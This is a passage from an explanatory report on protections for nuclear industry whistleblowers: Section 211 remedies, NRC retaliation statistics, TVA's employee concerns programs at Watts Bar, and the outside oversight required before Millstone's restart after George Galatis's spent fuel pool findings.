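Section 211 protects a worker who tells her employer about a suspected violation of the nuclear safety laws, or who refuses to take part in an illegal practice after telling the employer why it is illegal. It also covers reports to the NRC and testimony to Congress or in official proceedings. Several appeals courts had already extended the older law to internal reports, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* describes the amendment that explicitly protected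 them as ratifying the courts' position. The NRC encourages workers to go to their employer first, and without clear protection for internal reports, a worker who did so would have depended on the courts to interpret the statute broadly.

The burdens of proof matter most when an employer has more than one reason for its decision. Suppose a manager dismisses a technician partly because she is often late and partly because she reported a faulty valve. The technician needs to prove only that her report contributed to the decision, not that it was the main reason. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for lateness alone. This is a higher standard than "more likely than not," which is usual in civil cases.

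Congress thus put the heavier burden on the employer, which has the personnel files and knows why it acted. In English's case, GE would have had to show convincingly that it would have removed any technician who left stains on a table. The disciplinary records she failed to obtain in her state lawsuit could have been important evidence on that point.

A worker who wins can get her job back, along with back pay, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. The department cannot normally award punitive damages, although a court can when the department sues an employer that disobeys its order. The 1992 amendments also made explicit that Section 211 leaves workers' rights under other federal and state laws intact, in line with the Supreme Court's decision two years earlier.

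None of these remedies depends on the employer needing a nuclear licence or any other regulator's permission to operate. The Labor Department can order an employer to reinstate a worker, and the courts can enforce the order. Congress was therefore able to extend Section 211 to Energy Department contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill senators introduced in 2025, would also send workers' complaints to the Labor Department.

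### The NRC's separate case against the employer

The NRC has its own rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, which applies to reactor licensees, applicants for licences, and their contractors and subcontractors. A similar rule covers fuel plants like the one in Wilmington. The NRC can penalize the company and also bar individuals from the industry, so a manager who retaliates may be risking his own career.

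The worker must seek reinstatement and compensation through the Labor Department, whose proceedings the NRC takes no part in, so one dismissal can lead to two cases with different results. If the department or a court upholds a worker's claim, the NRC may ask the company what it is doing to keep other employees from becoming afraid to speak up. It sent no such requests in 2024.

The NRC's fines are small compared with what a dismissed worker can lose. In 2025 the agency proposed civil penalties totalling $203,400 for violations of all kinds, none of them against a reactor licensee, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*. That total is less than a sixth of the compensation English had sought almost four decades earlier. The NRC's control over a power company's licence is a greater threat to the company than the fines.

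Before the NRC investigates, the worker must make what lawyers call a prima facie showing. Her facts must support a reasonable inference of the four elements that investigators would later have to establish. English's case illustrates them:

- **Protected activity:** she reported safety problems to GE and the NRC.
- **Adverse action:** GE removed her from the laboratory and later ended her employment.
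- **Knowledge:** managers knew about her complaints, and Lees had her written list.
- **Connection:** her complaints were at least part of the reason for the action.

The connection is usually the hardest element to establish, because it depends on what managers were thinking. English could have pointed to the timing, since GE removed her three weeks after she handed over her list, while GE could have pointed to the table. At this stage the NRC leaves the competing explanations to the investigation.

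### Mediation and settlements

A worker who makes this showing can try mediation with the company before the NRC investigates. A neutral mediator helps the two sides negotiate, and either side can leave at any time. If the talks fail, the worker can still ask for an investigation. If the two sides settle, the NRC will not investigate or penalize the company for the alleged retaliation.

A worker who settles may get money or her job back. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* argues that mediation can limit the harm to the workplace faster than an investigation. But after a settlement, no one decides whether the company retaliated. Colleagues who saw the company punish the worker may never learn that it later paid her, and may remain just as reluctant to report a problem.

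A company might also use a settlement to buy a worker's silence. The NRC's rule therefore forbids any employment or settlement agreement that would stop or discourage a worker from giving safety information to the agency. A company may still pay a worker to drop a retaliation claim, but NRC staff check the settlement for such restrictions before accepting it as a reason to close the case.

The NRC made 18 offers of mediation in 2024, and eight led to agreements to mediate. By April 17, 2025, only one case mediated in 2024 had settled, and two remained open. In the past, about half of mediated cases have settled.

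### How often the NRC upholds a retaliation claim

Retaliation was the most common type of reactor concern that the NRC received in 2024. Of these concerns, 41% met the prima facie test, up from 39% in 2023. By April 30, 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024. Over the previous five years, it had substantiated an average of about 22% of all reactor concerns.

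If the NRC almost never finds in workers' favour, a worker may see little reason to let it name her to her employer. Some of her colleagues may decide not to report safety problems at all, because they don't expect the NRC to protect them from retaliation.

Weak claims may partly explain the low numbers. Well over half did not meet the prima facie test, which requires only a reasonable inference. Some of these workers may not have been involved in a safety report, or may have lost their jobs for other reasons. Others may have suffered retaliation but had no way to show what their managers knew. But this explains only the claims that never reached an investigation, and the NRC had not substantiated any of the stronger ones either.

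An investigation can take up to a year, and most of those stronger claims were still with investigators or in mediation in April 2025. The NRC had closed only 26% of the allegations that met the test, and in 83% of the closed cases the worker had withdrawn. The agency's later tables list 23 such allegations for 2024 at operating reactors and fuel facilities. Those figures fit six closed cases, five of them withdrawn. If so, only one case had closed for any other reason, which is too few to show how investigators judge retaliation claims.

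The withdrawals are harder to interpret because the NRC's published totals do not separate them by reason. These workers had made a plausible case and could have had mediation or an investigation, but chose to stop. A worker might withdraw because she has found a better job or realized that her evidence is thin. She might also expect to lose, or fear what will happen once the NRC gives the company her name. Withdrawals for either of the last two reasons would support the criticism.

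Completed investigations would provide better evidence. According to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, investigators opened 79 retaliation cases and closed 79 from fiscal 2021 through 2025. New cases rose from 11 in fiscal 2021 to 23 in fiscal 2025. Investigators closed 25 retaliation cases in fiscal 2025, and every investigation they closed that year, of any kind, was finished within 12 months. The backlog therefore cannot explain a low rate indefinitely.

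But the office did not report how many of those 25 claims it had substantiated. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) pointed out that the report, unlike those of earlier years, gave no total for substantiated wrongdoing. None of the cases the office described involved retaliation. Without these figures, workers cannot judge their chances, and the NRC cannot easily answer the criticism. An agency could publish such results without naming anyone and without having licensing power.

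It is also unclear whether fewer workers are coming forward. The NRC received 261 allegations of all kinds in 2024, close to the 268 it received in 2023. But it opened 23 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2025, well below the average of 40 a year that Morgan Lewis calculated for the four years before the pandemic. The drop could mean that there is less retaliation or that more workers keep quiet about it.

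The number of retaliation allegations that met the prima facie test fell sharply in 2025. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 22 at operating reactors in 2022, 28 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 8 in 2025, followed by 7 in the first five months of 2026. With numbers this small, a single project or employer can change the national trend. Ten of the 22 allegations in 2022 came from the new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. Ten of the 21 in 2024 came from the three nuclear plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company.

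## The Tennessee Valley Authority: an employee concerns program over four decades

Since 1980, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has had a formal policy of encouraging employees to voice concerns. In 1985 it paid an outside firm to interview thousands of workers at Watts Bar, a plant it was building in Tennessee. In 2016 the NRC found that operators at the same plant feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though TVA had a permanent employee concerns program by then. TVA's experience is therefore a good test of whether workers can trust a program their employer runs and pays for.

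### The 1985 interviews at Watts Bar

TVA began building Watts Bar in 1973 and was within a few months of starting its first reactor in 1985 when employees began voicing safety concerns, according to The Electricity Forum's *TVA will outline changes made to limit chilling environment for nuclear safety*. It had applied to the NRC for an operating licence but did not yet have one. On April 2, 1985, NRC officials told TVA that its employees were reluctant to express their views and had no assurance of anonymity if they did. The officials wanted results and "not just another paper program", according to meeting presentations that Shell (1985), a TVA engineer, sent to the NRC that August.

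TVA already had an internal office for such concerns, the Nuclear Safety Review Staff, set up in 1979. The office answered to TVA's general manager, not to the people building and running the plants, and workers could contact it anonymously. But in about five years only 45 employees brought it concerns. It evaluated 42 of these cases and substantiated 27 at least in part. Since most of the cases had some merit, TVA was probably missing valid concerns from workers who stayed away.

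TVA had tried to attract more reports at Bellefonte, another plant under construction, where the project manager was alarmed at how many employees were going to the NRC. The office stationed someone there one day a week. Within six months concerns fell to about one a month, and after a year they stopped. TVA credited better instruction of supervisors and ended the visits. But workers on a large construction site may also stop reporting because they have given up, and TVA offered no evidence to rule that out.

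At a meeting with the NRC in May 1985, TVA maintained that its program had largely worked but conceded that employees who took their concerns elsewhere might not trust its internal office. TVA's directors had already told all employees that an outside organization would take their concerns in confidence. TVA chose the Quality Technology Company, which opened a telephone hotline and planned to interview about 5,000 people, according to NRC's *Inspection of Watts Bar Nuclear Plant Employee Concerns Program* (1985). Because the firm meant to interview everyone, an interview would not show colleagues that a worker had complained.

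The firm wrote down each concern and kept the worker's identity in a confidential file that nobody at TVA could open. TVA received a version without the identifying details. Either the firm or the Nuclear Safety Review Staff then investigated concerns that might affect safety. In one *ERT Investigation Report*, Kemp examined a claim that a welder had made many joints on instrument lines without the right certification, and that someone had put false dates on the records to hide it. In another, Vadlamani examined a claim that a quality assurance engineer had told a colleague not to write up some lost documents.

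The investigation report went to the TVA managers responsible for the work. They had to propose a repair, consider whether other TVA plants might have the same fault, and say how they would prevent it from happening again. Either the firm or the Nuclear Safety Review Staff could send back an inadequate answer. Once both were satisfied, the firm told the worker what TVA would do.

Complaints of intimidation and harassment went instead to TVA's general counsel, so a worker who accused a manager of retaliation had to rely on the employer's own lawyers. The NRC also recognized that removing identifying details to protect confidentiality might leave a report that no longer described the concern properly.

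NRC inspectors visited in July 1985 and judged the program's procedures and independence generally adequate. The NRC planned to review about 20% of the reports on potentially safety-related concerns, and about 5% of the others to check that investigators had classified them correctly. For the most serious half of the safety sample, inspectors were to examine the firm's confidential files. They would also check some of the repairs themselves. This gave workers an outside check on both the firm and TVA, which an internal office could not have provided.

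TVA's follow-up program addressed more than 5,800 concerns, according to one of its reports in the NRC's files. A concern was any formal written description of something an employee thought unsafe, unjust, inefficient or inappropriate, so the total is not a count of safety faults. TVA sorted the concerns into eight categories, from welding and engineering to management and personnel relations, and prepared a separate report on intimidation, harassment and wrongdoing. Investigators grouped closely related concerns to examine them together.

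These investigators worked for TVA and could not see the interview files without breaking the firm's promises to workers. According to TVA's later account, NRC staff therefore went through every file and deleted anything that might identify a source. TVA's inspector general, who was independent of its management, checked the files again before the NRC passed the issues to the investigators. A company without a regulator would need another outsider whom workers trusted to remove identifying details.

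TVA spent 11 years reassessing and upgrading the first reactor. It needed the NRC's permission to start the plant, so it could not begin selling electricity with the concerns unresolved. But the long delay doesn't prove that TVA fixed everything. *Watts Bar Unbarred* (1995), a Chattanooga Free Press opinion piece by a critic of the plant, claimed that TVA had reworked Watts Bar extensively on paper but made few changes to the hardware, and that the employees who raised the concerns had lost their jobs or moved away.

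### How an employee concerns program works

By 2006 TVA had a permanent Concerns Resolution Staff, which the TVA Office of the Inspector General described as an alternative way to resolve differing views on nuclear safety. Larger contractors ran similar programs for their own employees.

The nuclear industry and the NRC have each published advice on running employee concerns programs. The industry's is NEI 97-05, from its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, and the NRC's is the 2005 guidance, RIS 2005-18. According to the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2004), NEI 97-05 concentrates on making these programs effective, while the NRC's guidance covers every process for finding and fixing problems, along with managers' behaviour, training and the prevention of retaliation. Both are voluntary, since no regulation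 requires a safety conscious work environment.

**Intake.** If a worker tells the program's staff about the uncertified welder, the person who takes the report may need to talk with the worker to understand the concern and its importance for safety. The NRC also recommends asking departing employees about safety, because they may mention things they were not comfortable raising while they worked there.

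**Confidentiality.** In 1985 TVA planned how its Nuclear Safety Review Staff would protect workers' identities. One person would replace each name with a number, and only that person could match the two. Whoever took the report would stay out of the investigation, and the investigators would get only the information they needed. This limits who can leak a name, but it cannot hide the identity of a worker who reports something only she could have seen.

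An investigator should not report to the manager whose work is in question. TVA tried to ensure this by placing its Nuclear Safety Review Staff under the general manager. The NRC's guidance does not prescribe a reporting line. Even an independent investigator usually cannot repair a weld or order a new test, and has to persuade the line managers to do it. The right to reject the managers' answer, which TVA gave the investigators in 1985, is therefore as important as the reporting line.

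An employee concerns program should update the worker while it investigates her concern, particularly if the investigation takes longer than expected. The NRC considers feedback most effective when it can also reach workers who want to remain anonymous. TVA planned to reach them by posting lists of completed reports on bulletin boards and keeping the reports in a room where any employee could read them.

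A worker who thinks the answer to her concern is wrong should be able to appeal. The NRC suggests mediation or a procedure for differing professional opinions, in which management formally considers an employee's disagreement with its position. In 1985 TVA employees could take an unresolved safety concern to the general manager and the board of directors, and then to the NRC for review by people TVA did not employ.

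Reports to senior managers can include measures of how well the program works. The NRC suggests tracking the age of open concerns and the share that workers raise anonymously. A company can also compare the number of concerns it receives internally with the number of allegations made to the NRC. The agency warns that no single measure is enough to show a weakness.

The guidance also recommends a review, separate from the employee concerns program, before a dismissal or other punishment takes effect. Senior managers can check whether the employee has recently raised a concern, whether the company has treated similar cases the same way, and whether the supervisor seems to be in an unusual hurry. At General Electric, managers could have used such a review to compare Vera English's punishment with others before she lost her job. Even if the punishment is justified, managers should consider whether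 other workers will see it as retaliation, and may delay it or explain it to the workforce.

### The 2016 letter and what inspectors found

After NRC investigators found that TVA had demoted a mechanic at its Browns Ferry plant for raising a safety concern, the NRC issued a confirmatory order in 2009 that legally required TVA to carry out some of these measures. A confirmatory order makes commitments that a company has agreed to legally binding, and this one covered all three of TVA's nuclear plants.

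In late 2015 the NRC began reviewing the work environment at Watts Bar because of what it had learned from inspections and allegations. In January 2016 someone also complained to the TVA inspector general's hotline, and the inspector general's office investigated and passed information to the NRC. On March 23 the NRC wrote to TVA that the Operations Department at Watts Bar had a "chilled work environment", the agency's term for one in which employees believe that raising safety concerns is discouraged or suppressed. In *TVA/Wetzel*, Kabat (2019) sent this letter and other documents to the Labor Department on behalf of a client with a complaint against TVA.

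The NRC had not found any serious safety violation, but it was concerned that people outside the control room were exerting undue influence on the NRC-licensed reactor operators. It also told TVA that the employee concerns program and other sources had given management opportunities to notice the problem, and that management had not fully acted on them. The NRC asked for a plan within 30 days and wanted it to address the program's past effectiveness.

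In September inspectors returned and spoke to 136 employees in interviews and focus groups. Nearly all said they would personally report a nuclear safety problem, but almost half thought retaliation was possible. Many were unwilling to raise problems they considered unrelated to nuclear safety, which for some included deficient procedures and long-standing equipment faults. Operators reported a slight improvement since the letter, but the inspectors found signs of the same problems in other departments.

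Most employees knew the employee concerns program existed. Many either didn't know it was supposed to be independent of management or didn't believe it was, and some doubted that managers would act on its findings. Workers confused the program's surveys with other questionnaires that asked for their work unit, age range and gender, so they didn't regard them as anonymous. Most couldn't recall hearing about the results or seeing any change before the next survey arrived.

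TVA's panel for monitoring safety culture missed the chilled environment at Watts Bar. In November 2015, while it was developing, the panel rated the plant's environment for raising concerns as a strength. Two months after the NRC's letter, the panel still rated it as acceptable, partly because surveys showed that most employees were willing to raise concerns. The surveys did not measure whether employees expected retaliation or thought that anyone would fix what they reported. Their results could be misleading, because nearly everyone the inspectors interviewed was willing to report a nuclear safety problem despite the chilled environment.

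Consultants hired by TVA's inspector general drew on more than 400 interviews and found warnings that went back years (TVA Office of the Inspector General, *Request for Final Action*, 2017). A 2013 survey had put Watts Bar in the bottom tenth of the industry for its safety conscious work environment and in the bottom quarter for its employee concerns program. TVA drew up a comprehensive plan in response, but the plan did not prevent the chilled environment.

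The consultants also doubted that the 51 corrective actions TVA promised after the NRC's letter would last. They thought TVA had blamed poor communication and employees' perceptions when the real causes included intimidation and retaliation by some senior managers at the site. They concluded that TVA management had improperly influenced the outcome of investigations that were supposed to be independent. TVA management generally agreed with their recommendations but argued that the information was dated and questioned the method and the inspector general's authority to review the matter.

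In March 2017 the NRC also criticized TVA, reporting that it had failed to carry out requirements of the 2009 order and had given the agency inaccurate information in its reply to the 2016 letter. From November 2014 to August 2016, TVA had not properly checked whether punishments at Watts Bar were lawful or might discourage others from speaking up, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NRC Order Outlines TVA Corrective Actions* (2017). TVA could have used these checks to find and stop retaliation even if workers did not trust the employee concerns program.

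After mediation with TVA in June 2017, the NRC issued a second order, according to Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*. TVA set up an executive review of personnel decisions to prevent retaliation and hired advisors on safety culture. The Chattanoogan's *NRC Issues TVA Confirmatory Order* reported that TVA also agreed to further training and an all-staff meeting at every site. TVA was still briefing the NRC on its progress in October 2018.

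In 2020 the NRC announced fines of nearly $1 million over an event at Watts Bar five years earlier, on November 11, 2015, according to RadWaste Monitor. The inspector general had cited Watts Bar that month as a case of TVA putting schedule ahead of safety. The violations had no consequences that day, but the NRC thought they could have in other circumstances, and it imposed some of the fines because it considered the violations wilful. TVA replied that it had since improved its operations and culture, and that NRC inspectors had noted the improvement. The fines were more than four times the total the NRC proposed for all licensees in 2025.

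### Whether workers can trust a program their employer pays for

TVA paid for the 1985 interviews, and they still brought in thousands of concerns, so employer funding alone does not necessarily keep workers silent. Comparing this response with the 45 employees who had used the internal office is not a fair measure of trust, because the outside firm invited everyone to talk while the office mostly waited for people to come. Workers in 1985 also had a promise of confidentiality that TVA could not override by opening the firm's files, and the NRC was checking the results.

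A comparison between TVA's plants suggests that local conditions matter too. In 2012 TVA found that employees at Browns Ferry did not see the employee concerns program's staff as competent and trustworthy. In the 2013 survey, Browns Ferry's program ranked in the second-best quarter of the industry, while those at Watts Bar and Sequoyah, TVA's third plant, ranked in the bottom quarter. But Browns Ferry was also under intense NRC scrutiny after a serious equipment failure, so the ranking cannot show how well its program would have done without a regulator. The ranking is also relative to other nuclear plants, so a program could rank well even if few workers trusted it.

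The role of TVA's lawyers is harder to reconcile with an independent program. In 1985 they received the complaints of intimidation. Three decades later, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*, they told the employee concerns program and others at TVA what wording to avoid. The group, a longstanding critic of the nuclear industry, thought this explained why TVA kept reporting that the problem was confined to one department. Lawyers have a legitimate duty to limit their client's liability, but a program that takes instructions from them on how to describe its findings will struggle to convince workers that it is independent.

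TVA's inspector general is also part of TVA, but someone at Watts Bar trusted the office enough to use its hotline. Federal law requires the inspector general to protect the identities of employees who come forward and to report to Congress. When TVA management asked him to withhold employees' comments from the public, he refused and removed only details that might identify the employees. This independence came from a statute and did not depend on the NRC's power over a licence. A company could give an internal office similar duties in its own rules, but its directors could later change those rules.

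None of these arrangements can force managers to act. At Watts Bar, the employee concerns program and the surveys had picked up signs of trouble before the NRC's letter. A program that employees trusted more would have collected more of these signs, but managers could still have ignored them.

### How much to leave to the company

When the NRC proposed its guidance in 2004, the industry asked it not to issue any. Writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, Dugger (2004) argued in *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* that companies are responsible for their own workplaces and know best which methods suit them. He expected inspectors to treat the guidance as a standard even though the NRC called it voluntary, which would lead large plants to spend money to avoid appearing to fall short. Smaller companies, he said, could not afford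 many of the practices.

Dugger also quoted former NRC chairman Richard Meserve's warning that too much regulation of safety culture could lead companies to settle for the minimum. This argument has some force, because a company can provide the required training and hotline without persuading anyone to use them. TVA's safety culture panel met regularly, kept minutes and rated Watts Bar favorably.

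The NRC issued the guidance anyway but made concessions. It dropped the label "best practices" and promised that inspectors would not use the document to assess plants. The industry had particularly objected to having senior managers review every punishment above an oral reprimand, which Dugger thought would distract them from running the plant safely. The final version recommended such reviews only as needed.

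Other commenters wanted the NRC to set minimum standards or a formal performance indicator, but the Commission had not approved minimum standards. Another objection was that nobody had objectively shown that the recommended practices worked. The NRC had drawn them from inspections of troubled programs, reviews of successful ones and discussions with people in the industry. This experience is useful, but it cannot separate the effect of a hotline or an appeal process from the effect of good managers.

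Events at Watts Bar strengthened the case for binding rules. In October 2016 the NRC told TVA that it was not meeting the Commission's expectations for a safety conscious work environment, but inspectors had found no violation that was more than minor. The following year the NRC could cite TVA for neglecting its checks on punishments, because the 2009 order had made those checks compulsory. The industry had wanted to leave similar reviews to each company's discretion.

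TVA neglected the checks for almost two years despite the order, so a binding requirement is no substitute for managers who want to hear bad news. But the order did give the NRC something to enforce once it found out. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the agency should have gone further. It considered conditions at Watts Bar comparable to those at Millstone and Davis-Besse, two plants that the NRC had not allowed to operate until their safety culture problems were corrected. By the time of the 2016 letter, the NRC had licensed both reactors at Watts Bar, and it let TVA keep running the plant while TVA tried to regain its workers' trust.

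## Millstone: outside oversight as a condition of restart

Two decades before its letter about Watts Bar, the NRC was stricter with Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Waterford, Connecticut. It refused to let the owner restart any of the reactors until the company had changed how it treated workers who raised safety concerns and an outside firm had checked the changes. The case began when an engineer looked up a number he needed to order a spare part.

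### What George Galatis found

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, Millstone's owner. In March 1992, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, he was checking the specifications for a replacement part in the spent fuel pool's cooling system at Unit 1, the plant's oldest reactor. He needed to know how much heat the system had to remove. The plant's safety report should have given the figure, but it contained no calculation for the way the company actually refuelled the reactor.

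To refuel a reactor, operators shut it down and replace about a third of its fuel. The used fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, especially in the first days after shutdown, so operators store it in a deep pool and cool the water with heat exchangers. The more fuel they move into the pool, and the sooner they move it, the more heat the cooling system must remove. Millstone's operators regularly moved all the fuel, which is called a full-core offload. They sometimes unloaded fuel just 65 hours after shutdown, far sooner than the rules allowed, according to Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness*.

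Galatis told Time that the company was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool that engineers had analyzed for 8 million. Moving the whole core into the pool makes the reactor easier to maintain, and it can be safe if the cooling system is large enough. But nobody had shown that Millstone's system could remove that much heat, especially if part of it failed while the whole core was in the pool. If cooling stopped altogether, the water would heat up nearly three times as fast as the analysis assumed, leaving operators less time to restore cooling before the pool boiled and released radioactive steam into the plant.

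In May 1993 Galatis wrote to DeBarba, the vice president of nuclear engineering, who set up a task force because Galatis was threatening to go to the NRC. DeBarba later told Time that Galatis's calculations were too conservative, that the pool had never boiled, and that operators would have plenty of time to correct any problem. He described the dispute as a legitimate difference of professional opinion. The company's experience showed only that the pool stayed cool when the equipment worked, and the missing analysis was meant to determine what would happen if the equipment failed.

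On August 21, 1995, Galatis and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC. According to the NRC (1996), they alleged that the company had knowingly violated Unit 1's licence for about 20 years and had made false statements to obtain earlier changes to it. They asked the NRC to reject the company's pending request to amend the licence to deal with its refuelling practices. A federal official told The Christian Science Monitor that this might be the first time a utility employee had sought government help to close the plant he helped oversee (*Engineer Asks NRC To Close Own Nuke Plant*).

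In October the head of the NRC's reactor office replied that the petition fell outside the scope of the relevant rules. Two weeks later the agency granted the amendment, and the company began moving fuel the next morning, Time reported.

### What the NRC already knew

NRC staff had known about the offloads for years. On November 30, 1995, the NRC's chairman wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut about the findings of the agency's inspector general. Regional staff knew that Millstone emptied the whole core into the pool, but they told the inspector general they had not known this differed from the normal refuelling described in the final safety analysis report, in which a licensee describes its plant and analyzes its safety. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to examine the practice. According to Time, Galatis found records suggesting that both groups had known of it since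 at least 1987.

The inspectors had enough expertise to understand the problem, but they were unfamiliar with the relevant parts of the safety report. They didn't compare the report with what they saw, so they had no reason to question something the plant did repeatedly during refuelling. The company's engineers made a similar mistake. The NRC found that when they analyzed the pool for earlier licence amendments, nobody asked whether the cases they were analyzing matched what operators did. Galatis noticed the discrepancy because his task required a specific number from the report.

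Two engineers, David Lochbaum and Don Prevatte, had also warned the NRC about this type of pool, reporting problems with fuel pool cooling at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. According to Time, the agency conceded that they had some valid points and in 1993 sent a notice to the 35 American reactors with a similar design, including Millstone 1. It required no action and left plant owners to decide whether they had a problem.

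Galatis found a draft NRC inspection report on the fuel pool in the company's files and believed that NRC officials were coaching the company through the amendment. The inspector general's finding supports a less sinister explanation, that NRC staff saw the practice and did not realize it broke the rules. Either way, an employee's report was of little use while the agency treated the practice as settled. According to Time, an NRC spokeswoman later acknowledged that the agency could have stopped the offloads earlier.

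The NRC surveyed other plants and found that nine sites with 15 reactors needed to change either their practices or their licensing documents to make the two match. It considered the safety margins adequate, which lends some support to DeBarba's view of the immediate danger. But the discrepancy Galatis had identified existed well beyond Millstone, and the NRC's routine inspections had not corrected it.

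### How all three reactors came to be shut down

Unit 1 had stopped for planned refuelling on November 4, 1995. In December the NRC told the company to explain, before restarting the unit, how it would comply with the unit's licence and safety report. The company's analysis of the errors in that safety report suggested that the other two reactors might have similar problems. The company shut down Unit 2 in February 1996 because debris might clog valves in an emergency cooling system, and Unit 3 in March because valves that help seal the reactor's containment did not meet NRC requirements, according to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998).

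The company had shut down all three Millstone reactors itself, for technical reasons. In June 1996 the NRC moved them to the most serious category on its watch list, so they could not restart without a vote of the commissioners. In August the NRC ordered the company to hire an outside contractor to check its corrections to the plant's design and records.

The NRC appointed a group to review ten years of employee concerns at Millstone. The group found that workers had brought the agency an average of 42 allegations a year, and took this as a sign that the company's program was not resolving their concerns. It also found that managers were reluctant to admit mistakes and that workers did not think the company properly disciplined managers who retaliated.

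The company already knew about these problems but had faced little consequence for leaving them alone. In 1991 an internal group reported a lack of trust and respect between employees and managers. In May 1995 a contractor found that the old culture persisted. In January 1996 another internal team found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns, and that the company had not carried out earlier recommendations effectively.

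### The order of October 1996

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996), dated October 24, set two conditions for restarting any Millstone reactor. The company had 60 days to submit and begin a comprehensive plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had 30 days to propose an independent organization to oversee the plan.

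The company would hire the overseer, but the NRC had to approve both the organization and its methods. Nobody on the team could have been directly involved in the activities it would examine. The team would have unrestricted access to the site after passing the usual security checks. It had to report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least every quarter, so the company could not soften the findings before the NRC saw them. The company had to respond to every recommendation.

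The NRC also planned for workers who took their concerns to the overseer. The overseer would first encourage a worker to tell the company or, if she preferred not to, the NRC. If she refused both, the overseer had to accept the allegation and forward it to the NRC. The overseer had to limit who learned her name but could not withhold it from the NRC. This gave workers another way to report without creating a set of concerns unknown to the NRC.

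The NRC set no end date for the oversight. It would continue until the company's performance convinced the agency that the company had corrected the conditions that led to the order.

### What Little Harbor Consultants measured

The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, whose team included people who had run or advised employee concerns programs and a lawyer who specialized in wrongful dismissal. NRC staff interviewed each member by telephone and required sworn statements of financial independence. The firm's contract barred it from any further work for Northeast Utilities until 12 months after the order ended. *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) explained that this restriction was meant to keep the firm from writing flattering reports in the hope of future business.

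Little Harbor assessed Millstone against 12 attributes of a strong safety culture. It interviewed 239 workers in the summer of 1997, which gave it a baseline for judging later changes, and another 298 in February 1998. The workers came from every department and work group. Interviewers asked whether workers were willing to raise concerns, trusted the company to handle them, and questioned things that looked wrong.

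The consultants read the employee concerns program's case files, watched its staff take new concerns, and examined how the plant investigated faults, rather than relying on what workers told them in interviews. In July 1997 they reported that the program did not consistently follow its own manual or resolve concerns properly, and that some employees had lost confidence in it.

That summer the company also disciplined people connected with its training department and took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Little Harbor investigated both cases for possible retaliation. The company reversed its action against the contractors and set up a board of senior managers to review proposed punishments, from written reprimands to dismissals. TVA later neglected a similar safeguard at Watts Bar.

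Between May 1997 and April 1998, Little Harbor, the NRC and the company held nine public meetings near the plant. Little Harbor presented its findings there, and from late 1997 it graded the company on a colour scale that ran from green (world class) through three shades of yellow to red (significant weakness). Red or the lowest yellow meant that the reactor was not ready to restart. Residents could therefore follow the company's progress without seeing confidential case files.

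By March 1998 Little Harbor had made about 111 recommendations. The company had answered all but four of them by April 1. The consultants fully accepted 43 of the answers and accepted another 24 subject to further monitoring, but 40 still needed evaluation.

The NRC also evaluated the overseer, Little Harbor. It found that the firm's first quarterly report only referred readers to slides from earlier meetings, and that the firm had not formally tracked the company's answers to its recommendations. Little Harbor then wrote a fuller report and began tracking the answers. The NRC would not have caught these weaknesses if it had only approved a competent firm at the start.

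### What the company had to show before restart

The company defined four criteria of its own for restarting a reactor:

- Employees were willing to raise concerns.
- Managers evaluated, prioritized and resolved those concerns effectively.
- The employee concerns program dealt effectively with issues that employees could not resolve elsewhere.
- Line managers found and corrected problems in the work environment.

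Letting the company write its own criteria was a risk, but others also evaluated the company. Little Harbor used its own 12 attributes to grade the company on those criteria, and NRC staff did a separate evaluation. A panel of Millstone employees also had to agree to the restart.

The company had expanded its employee concerns program from three or four full-time staff before the order to about 25 in April 1998, many of them contractors. NRC evaluators read 18 of the program's case files and found that investigators had been unbiased and had protected workers' identities. They also confirmed for two of the cases that the company had completed the corrective action. In Little Harbor's latest results, 88% of the program users it contacted said they would use it again. That is a good sign, though it leaves out workers who had never trusted the program enough to try it.

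Concerns raised with the company rose from 96 in 1996 to 199 in 1997. Allegations to the NRC rose from 71 to 74, the most at any nuclear plant that year. NRC staff thought employees were responding to encouragement to speak up, and did not treat the high number of allegations as evidence of failure.

NEAC, a council that advised Connecticut on nuclear energy, called the change in culture the most difficult condition for restart and considered any verdict on it subjective. It found that some employees were still uncomfortable reporting concerns to management. Little Harbor itself noted that the company was using an extraordinary level of resources to support the new work environment, so it was unclear what would happen when the company cut back.

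In April 1998 Little Harbor judged the company acceptable on all four criteria, and NRC staff agreed. On June 15, after separate reviews of Unit 3's equipment and operations, the commissioners authorized the unit to restart. It started in July, and Unit 2 followed in 1999. For economic reasons, the company never reopened Unit 1.

The changes came too late to help Galatis, who left in 1996 with a severance agreement after four years of pressure, according to Christianity Today. Paul Blanch, who had also left Millstone after a discrimination dispute, returned as a consultant to its employee concerns program. He told an NRC meeting that most people who make allegations are "banished" from the industry.

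### Ending the oversight

In January 1999 NRC staff recommended closing the order. The company had maintained its progress for seven months after the staff first judged it ready, with little involvement from Little Harbor, and fewer workers were going to the NRC. The staff still saw "some fragility" in the programs, particularly because the company was about to reorganize its management.

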